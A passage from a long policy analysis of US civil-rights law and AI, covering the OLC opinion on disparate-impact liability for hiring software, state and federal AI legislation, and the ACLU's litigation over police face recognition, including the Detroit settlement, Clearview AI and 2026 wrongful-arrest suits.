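Her first difficulty is proving cause. From her first filing, she would have to allege facts showing that the tool itself, not outside conditions or some other hiring practice, produced the gap. At that stage, a rejected applicant rarely knows the pass rates. The employer could also attribute the gap to differences in work history that it did not create. Title VII already requires proof of cause, but it lets a claimant challenge a whole decision process if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. That exception could matter a great deal for a model that combines hundreds of inputs.

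OLC's test would make business necessity much easier to show. It requires only that a practice be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and OLC presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are related to the job. The employer in the example relied on a validation study but could probably win this step without one. OLC objects to the EEOC's validation rules partly because of their cost. The rules list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that compares test scores with job performance.

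The claimant's last argument would rest on the fairer version of the tool that her expert produced. She would have to prove that it was equally effective, counting cost and other burdens. The employer would win if it produced a credible estimate that switching would be expensive, or an expert who doubted the new version's accuracy, because OLC says that a reasonable dispute about cost or effectiveness is not enough to infer discrimination.

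She could still succeed if the alternative clearly had no disadvantage, because OLC accepts that refusing such an alternative would suggest a discriminatory motive. Such cases may be more common with software than with older tests, since a developer can often produce and compare many versions of a model cheaply.

But adopting the fairer version voluntarily is risky for an employer under OLC's reasoning, which treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. In the example, the switch would let 70 more Black applicants and 40 fewer white applicants pass. An employer might therefore face a claim from white applicants if it switched to reduce the gap, or from Black applicants if it refused to switch.

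### Replies to the opinion

In a reply essay, law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that OLC misdescribes the law it calls unconstitutional, according to Legal Theory Blog's summary, *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Title VII does not require racial proportionality, because an employer can keep a test with unequal effects if the test is justified. They also say that OLC offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and that Congress had the power to enact it.

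The point about evidence is good. *Ricci* shows that one city reacted to the threat of liability by acting on race, but it also shows that the law already punished that reaction. The Court added that, before using a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Choosing between two versions of a hiring model before anyone applies looks more like designing a test than discarding the results of one that people have already taken. OLC could answer that most employers who adjust their hiring to avoid a suit never appear in a court record. That is plausible, but establishing it would require data on employers' behaviour.

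OLC's interpretation also fits poorly with the history of Title VII. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, which required a high-school diploma and a general intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to job performance. OLC now presumes that high-school graduation requirements and aptitude tests are job-related. It tries to reconcile this presumption with *Griggs* by noting that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect, so intentional discrimination was a serious possibility. But the Court relied on the consequences of the requirements and accepted a finding that the company had no discriminatory intent.

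Twenty years later, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) points out that the 1991 amendment required employers to prove business necessity, overriding a Supreme Court decision that had put the burden on workers. OLC leaves that burden with the employer but makes it very easy to meet. Congress also stated that it was restoring the *Griggs* concept of business necessity, which is hard to reconcile with a defence that requires only a "convenient" practice.

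A group of former EEOC leaders called disparate impact protections "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated decision systems, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They warned that OLC's test would let employers use AI tools without validating them.

The critics have the better argument under the current statute and the precedents interpreting it. OLC may still persuade the Supreme Court, since *Callais* suggests that a majority will narrow a civil-rights statute for similar reasons.

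### Who can still enforce the law

An OLC opinion guides the executive branch but does not amend a statute, overrule a precedent or bind a judge. In March 2026, for example, a federal court in California rejected OLC's interpretation of the law that funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). No court had ruled on the test proposed in the disparate impact opinion when Epstein Becker Green wrote about it. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advised employers to expect litigants to use OLC's arguments in future cases.

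Rejected applicants can therefore still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII after filing a charge with the EEOC. But they lose the agency's help in getting evidence. The EEOC can subpoena an employer's records during an investigation, before any lawsuit, whereas a private claimant usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before she can demand them.

The opinion is also narrower than its publicity might suggest. OLC expressly did not address age discrimination, so its reasoning does not apply to the age claim against Workday. It also does not apply to the ACLU's medical-examination argument against Emotify, which is based on disability law.

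States have moved in the other direction, so workers' protection increasingly depends on where they apply. Epstein Becker Green reports that New York and New Jersey expanded disparate impact liability in employment in December 2025, that Illinois and Maryland passed bills to codify it, and that California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota already recognised it.

### Housing, credit and federal funding

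Agencies have also moved against disparate impact outside employment. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing it from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its own disparate impact rule under the Fair Housing Act.

The credit change threatens claimants more than the housing change does. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate impact claims, so tenants can bring them whether or not HUD has a rule. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also allows them, and that law's text does not mention unequal effects. Borrowers have relied heavily on the regulation for decades. Without it, a lender sued over its underwriting model has a much stronger argument that the Act allows no such claim.

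Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers discrimination by recipients of federal money, including many schools, hospitals and police forces. In 2001 the Supreme Court decided that private individuals could not sue to enforce the Title VI regulations on disparate impact, which left enforcement to the government. The Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact regulations in December 2025. A person harmed by a recipient's software can still allege intentional discrimination under Title VI, but she cannot sue to enforce the kind of disparate-impact rules that the department has stopped enforcing.

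### New AI laws and federal preemption

The ACLU wants Congress to set a minimum standard for automated decision systems and let states add to it. It supports the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced in December 2025. The bill would prohibit algorithms that discriminate in important decisions, including through disparate impact. It would also require independent evaluations before and after deployment, and let individuals sue. These provisions address missing records and reliance on a government agency, the claimant's two main difficulties in the hiring example. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is not law when the current session ends in January 2027.

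Business groups commonly reply that existing law already forbids discrimination by software and that separate state rules would add cost and conflict with one another. The ACLU and Archer also make it their central claim that existing law applies, but they disagree with business groups about what follows from it. A statute can cover a hiring tool and still protect nobody if applicants cannot see how the tool works, the agency with subpoena power will not investigate, and few people can afford an expert. The argument that existing law is enough is less persuasive now that the EEOC no longer enforces all of it.

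The complaint about conflicting rules has more substance, and Colorado is its main test. In 2024 the state passed the first broad American law against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, but it never took effect. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), Colorado replaced it on 14 May 2026 with the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which applies from 1 January 2027.

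In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the state's draft rules go beyond the new statute and differ needlessly from similar laws elsewhere. He asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, or for staged deadlines. The attorney general had offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations," but Crenshaw answered that a policy statement does not bind future enforcement. He is right, and the same limit applies when an agency promises to protect rejected applicants. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

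It is unclear whether Colorado will enforce the law in January. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April. That suit challenged the earlier statute, and the attorney general has continued to write rules for the new one.

The Trump administration's objection to Colorado resembles OLC's argument about Title VII. In a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, Trump claimed that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that federal officials were still singling out Colorado's ban in a new proposal in July 2026, two months after its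 repeal.

An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so supporters of preemption need Congress or the courts. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a five-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*.

Two drafts followed in 2026. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described a House proposal to preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Because the proposal refers to "development," a state could argue that it doesn't cover a law about how employers use hiring software, but duties on the vendor that built the software would be more likely to be preempted. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft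 that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft has become law.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats want to regulate AI quickly but are still debating how. Democratic control improves the prospects of a bill like the AI Civil Rights Act, although Trump could veto it. Congress could also require the EEOC to report on its disparate impact work, but making an unwilling agency bring the cases would be much harder.

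## Police face recognition: prohibition or regulation

Private individuals cannot bring disparate impact claims under Title VI, so most people arrested because face recognition software misidentified them rely on the Fourth Amendment. It requires police to have probable cause for an arrest, which means enough reliable evidence to reasonably believe that the person committed the crime. Archer spoke in 2021 of extending the Fourth Amendment to high-tech surveillance, but the ACLU's lawyers and state affiliates have made the detailed arguments about face recognition.

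### From a camera image to an arrest

A search begins with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that often comes from a security camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers describing its features. It compares this template with those of stored photographs, usually mugshots or driving-licence pictures, and produces a list of candidates ranked by similarity score. An examiner or detective chooses one to investigate. Police may then put that person's photograph in a line-up and, if a witness picks it, ask a judge for an arrest warrant.

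The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a Florida man named Robert Dillon, explains that a face recognition score measures how close two pictures' templates are, on a scale the developer chose. A 93% score therefore does not mean a 93% probability that the pictures show the same person. Many systems return their highest-scoring candidates even when the culprit is not in the database, in which case every candidate is wrong.

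Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. Suppose police compare a probe image with photographs of 10 million different people, and the software reports a false match once in every million comparisons. The search will produce about ten wrong candidates. If the culprit is also in the database and the software finds him, ten of the eleven people on the list are innocent. Over many such searches, if the culprit was in the database and found only half the time, about one candidate in 21 would be the right person.

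A stricter threshold would remove most of the wrong candidates, but it would also miss more culprits, especially when the probe image is poor. Real databases can be larger than the one in this example. Florida's FACES system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022.

A witness may not catch a false match. The software selected the candidate because he looks like the culprit, and officers then fill the rest of the line-up with people who look like the candidate. An innocent candidate is therefore likely to be the closest match to the witness's memory, so the witness's choice adds little to the evidence from the software. By July 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the wrong person from a photo line-up.

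### The ACLU's two objections

The ACLU's first objection is that errors harm Black people most. The ACLU of Michigan points out that all three people Detroit police wrongly arrested after face recognition searches were Black. The software may produce more false matches for Black faces, but police may also search for Black suspects more often, which better software would not change. Other people are also at risk; in Dillon's case, police were looking for a white man.

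The other objection is to surveillance, and it would remain even if the software never made a mistake, because greater accuracy would make monitoring more effective. Police who can identify anyone from a photograph can find out who attended a protest or visited a clinic without asking anybody. The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* warned of "covert and remote surveillance" on an unprecedented scale and noted that people cannot change their biometric identifiers. Florida agencies have used FACES to scan peaceful protesters, according to *Wrongful Arrest Exposes Failures in One of the Oldest Police Face-Recognition Tools*.

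The ACLU wants lawmakers to ban all police use of face recognition, including searches that start from a single still image. After the Detroit settlement described below, Nathan Freed Wessler, a deputy director of its Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project, cited the bans in Boston, Minneapolis and San Francisco as examples, according to Metro Times. For private companies, the ACLU mainly wants a narrower rule requiring them to notify people and obtain written consent before collecting their faceprints, as Illinois law does. Such a rule still lets people unlock a phone with their own face.

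At least twenty jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition, including Vermont and Jackson, Mississippi. Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict it. Where police still use the technology, the ACLU negotiates and files lawsuits to get rules on its use.

### The case for regulated use

Police forces answer that a search produces only a lead, which officers must check. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that results "are never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear. It blamed Dillon's arrest on the officer who treated a result as probable cause. On this view, forces should train and discipline officers rather than give up a tool that may identify a killer from the only picture they have of him.

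Vendors can also point to large gains in accuracy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these algorithms, reported in 2018 that the best one failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, down from 4% in 2014.

Those failures are misses, but a wrongful arrest begins with a false match. In a 2019 study of 189 algorithms, NIST found that when comparing one face with another, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some demographic groups as for others. In searches of mugshot databases, which are closer to what police do, false matches were more common for Black women, but some of the most accurate algorithms had little or no gap. NIST still publishes results for new algorithms by sex, age and region of birth. The gaps persist, although their size depends heavily on the algorithm.

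In the example above, if the software made false matches ten times as often for Black women, a search of 10 million of their photographs would produce about a hundred wrong candidates instead of ten. The ACLU's argument about racial error is therefore strong against some products and weaker against the best ones. NIST's tests cannot show how often police arrest the wrong person, because they evaluate algorithms and not how detectives use them. NIST's best accuracy figures also come from good portrait photographs, whereas Dillon's lawyers believe that the probe image in his case was an officer's phone picture of a screen playing security footage.

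The 15 known wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of searches. Georgetown Law researchers found in 2016 that police were searching the Florida system alone about 8,000 times a month. According to the ACLU of Georgia, supporters of the technology called an early case an isolated mistake, but the arrests continued. The true number of wrongful arrests is almost certainly higher than 15. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but the case did not become public until April 2026. Other suspects may never learn that police used face recognition, or may plead guilty to end the case.

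Warning police that a match is only a lead has not been a reliable safeguard. The ACLU of Maryland quotes a Detroit policy from September 2019 stating, partly in capital letters, that a result was not a positive identification. Detroit police still arrested Robert Williams four months later and Porcha Woodruff in 2023. Jacksonville Beach, whose police obtained the warrant for Dillon, had a similar written rule. An officer can run a line-up after the search and believe that this counts as the further investigation the rule requires. These cases are good evidence that warnings are inadequate, but stricter rules might work better.

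### Williams v. Detroit

Detroit accepted stricter rules to settle a lawsuit by Williams. In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in the city, and a face recognition search wrongly linked the security footage to Williams's driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had watched the footage but had not witnessed the theft then picked Williams from a police photo line-up. Officers arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about thirty hours.

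Williams sued in April 2021 under the Fourth Amendment and Michigan's civil-rights act, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. The ACLU, its Michigan affiliate and a University of Michigan law clinic represented him. The ACLU says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application.

Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The city did not admit liability. The other terms are in an agreement attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

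Detroit police may now search only still images, and only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. They need reasonable suspicion that the search will provide relevant information. They may not use face recognition on live or recorded video, on mobile devices, to predict crime or to assess anyone's immigration status. They also may not search for people solely because of their political or religious views or a protected trait. An officer who breaks these rules faces dismissal.

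An examiner must reject a probe image of unsuitable quality. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve any lead. The report on the lead must disclose the original image, any edits to it and any features that make the result less reliable. Police must attach this report to a warrant request and give it to prosecutors if charges are filed.

The rules on line-ups address the lookalike problem. Before showing photographs to a witness, police need independent, reliable evidence that the suspect committed the crime, and a face recognition lead does not count. The line-up may not contain the photograph from the search. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and must view the photographs one at a time with an officer who does not know which is the suspect. Even if the witness picks the suspect, police need further independent evidence to make an arrest, and two commanding officers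 must approve the arrest in writing.

Detroit also agreed to audit cases from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a face recognition search led to an arrest or warrant. It must tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The city must train its officers for four years and may not weaken the new protections during that time. The federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

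Under these rules, police could not have run the search that led to Williams, because shoplifting is not on the list of crimes. They could still have run one in Woodruff's case, a robbery and carjacking, so her protection would have depended on the requirements for line-ups and evidence. None of the wrongful arrests listed in Dillon's complaint took place in Detroit after the settlement. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since such cases can take years to become public.

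Williams welcomed the safeguards but told reporters he would prefer that police "not use it at all", according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting* (2024).

### Clearview AI

In its case against Clearview AI, the ACLU challenged the collection of faceprints itself. Clearview built its database from people's online photographs and by 2022 claimed to have more than 10 billion faceprints. The ACLU, its Illinois affiliate and four other groups sued in May 2020 under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to notify people and get their written consent before taking a faceprint. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to show that Clearview had misidentified anyone or treated any group worse.

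Clearview settled in May 2022 without admitting fault. Under the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, it may not give private companies or individuals anywhere in the country access to the database, with narrow exceptions. This ban is permanent unless a change in the law allows such access. Until May 2027, Clearview also may not serve state or local agencies in Illinois, including the police, or private companies there.

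Clearview also agreed to stop giving individual police officers free trial accounts without their employers' approval. For five years it must try to filter out photographs from Illinois. Residents can have their faces blocked from search results, but they have to send Clearview a photograph first.

Police outside Illinois kept their access to Clearview, as did federal agencies everywhere, including in Illinois. Clearview had to delete its old faceprints but could make them again for government work. The company called the settlement "a huge win", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*. The ACLU also called it a big win. Both had some reason to, since the settlement closed most of the private market to Clearview but let it keep most of its government customers.

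### The 2026 cases

The ACLU's main current case is Dillon's. It represents him alongside its Florida affiliate and a law firm. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. A sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face recognition search and reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was a "93% match". The restaurant's manager, who had called the culprit a regular customer, then picked Dillon from a line-up.

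Dillon told the investigating officer that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. A search of licence-plate cameras found neither of his vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. According to the complaint, the officer mentioned none of this in his warrant application. Dillon was arrested in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

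Dillon's claims rest entirely on the Fourth Amendment. He is suing two officers, the city and the Jacksonville sheriff. A city is not liable merely because it employs an officer who broke the law, so he must show that the city's own policy or failure to train officers caused the violation. He is asking for damages and a court order requiring safeguards, not a ban.

The complaint also describes how the same sheriff's office arrested Jalil Richardson in March 2026 after an "85% match" and a line-up. He spent nearly three months in jail, although he had been at work in North Carolina at the time of the crime.

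In September 2023, a face recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, identified Jason Killinger as a man the casino had barred for sleeping there, and a police officer arrested him. A private lawyer brought the original suit, set out in *Complaint* (Keyser-Cooper, 2026). Futurism reported that a judge later allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant. The ACLU and the Innocence Project began supporting him in September 2026, according to *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit* (Burt, 2026). The city's liability depends largely on how it trained its officers. The case exposes a gap in bans on police searches, since an officer can still act on a match from a private company's system.

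Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, sued Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives for $10 million in September 2026. The ACLU includes her in its list of wrongful arrests, but ABC News, in *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), reported no ACLU role in her suit. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had run the face on a bank thief's fake ID through face recognition software, which returned Lipps's social media photograph. Lipps says she did not resemble the woman in the banks' security footage. She spent more than five months in custody, part of it while Tennessee dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. Prosecutors dropped the charges after seeing bank records that placed her in Tennessee.

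The most important ruling came in a Kentucky case in which the ACLU has no reported role. Alain Vizcay Osorio sued a detective in Florence who had allegedly relied on face recognition alone to identify him as a check-fraud suspect. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

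The ruling is preliminary, other judges do not have to follow it, and the detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling also does not settle how much corroboration police need. Dillon's and Richardson's cases both involved a line-up, so the defendants in those cases can argue that a witness corroborated the match. The ACLU's explanation of how lookalikes contaminate line-ups answers that argument.

Judges also need to know about a match before they can evaluate it. In April 2026 the ACLU and three other groups filed a brief supporting Qeyeon Tolbert, the defendant in an Ohio homicide case. They argued that a detective concealed a face recognition search when he applied for a search warrant, according to *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

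### Immigration agents and licence-plate cameras

Most of these safeguards do not address how immigration agents use face recognition. In 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs someone in the street, and the app compares the picture with government photographs, including those of travellers at the border. According to a government document the site later published, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the pictures for 15 years, even those of citizens.

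Detroit's rules would forbid its own police to do this, but they do not bind federal agents. In July 2021, the ACLU argued that face recognition fuels racist systems of policing and immigration and called on Congress to act, according to headlines in its *News & Commentary about Face Recognition Technology*. A more accurate app would lead to fewer mistaken detentions, but it would also help agents identify people who came to watch or protest a raid.

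The ACLU's 2026 campaign against Flock Safety raises the same problem with cameras that track cars instead of faces. Flock's roadside cameras record the number plate and appearance of passing cars, along with the time and place. Police can search these records later, often across many towns. The cameras sometimes misread plates, but the ACLU's privacy objection is strongest when they read them correctly, because accurate records let an officer trace where someone has driven.

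In November, the Crow's Nest news digest *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026) listed reports that officers in three police departments had used Flock databases for unauthorised searches or personal tracking. It also linked to a report that ICE officers were scanning cars at random with plate readers, contrary to their department's privacy rules.

Plate records can also help innocent people. They supported Dillon's account, although the officer allegedly kept them from the judge. Rules could preserve some of that benefit while limiting the tracking. New Hampshire requires police to delete most plate records within three minutes, which lets them look for a stolen car but not reconstruct a driver's past movements. That limit would also have erased the records that helped Dillon. Some towns have chosen to go without the cameras, and in November 2026 the city council in Menomonie,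 Wisconsin, voted to cut them from its budget.
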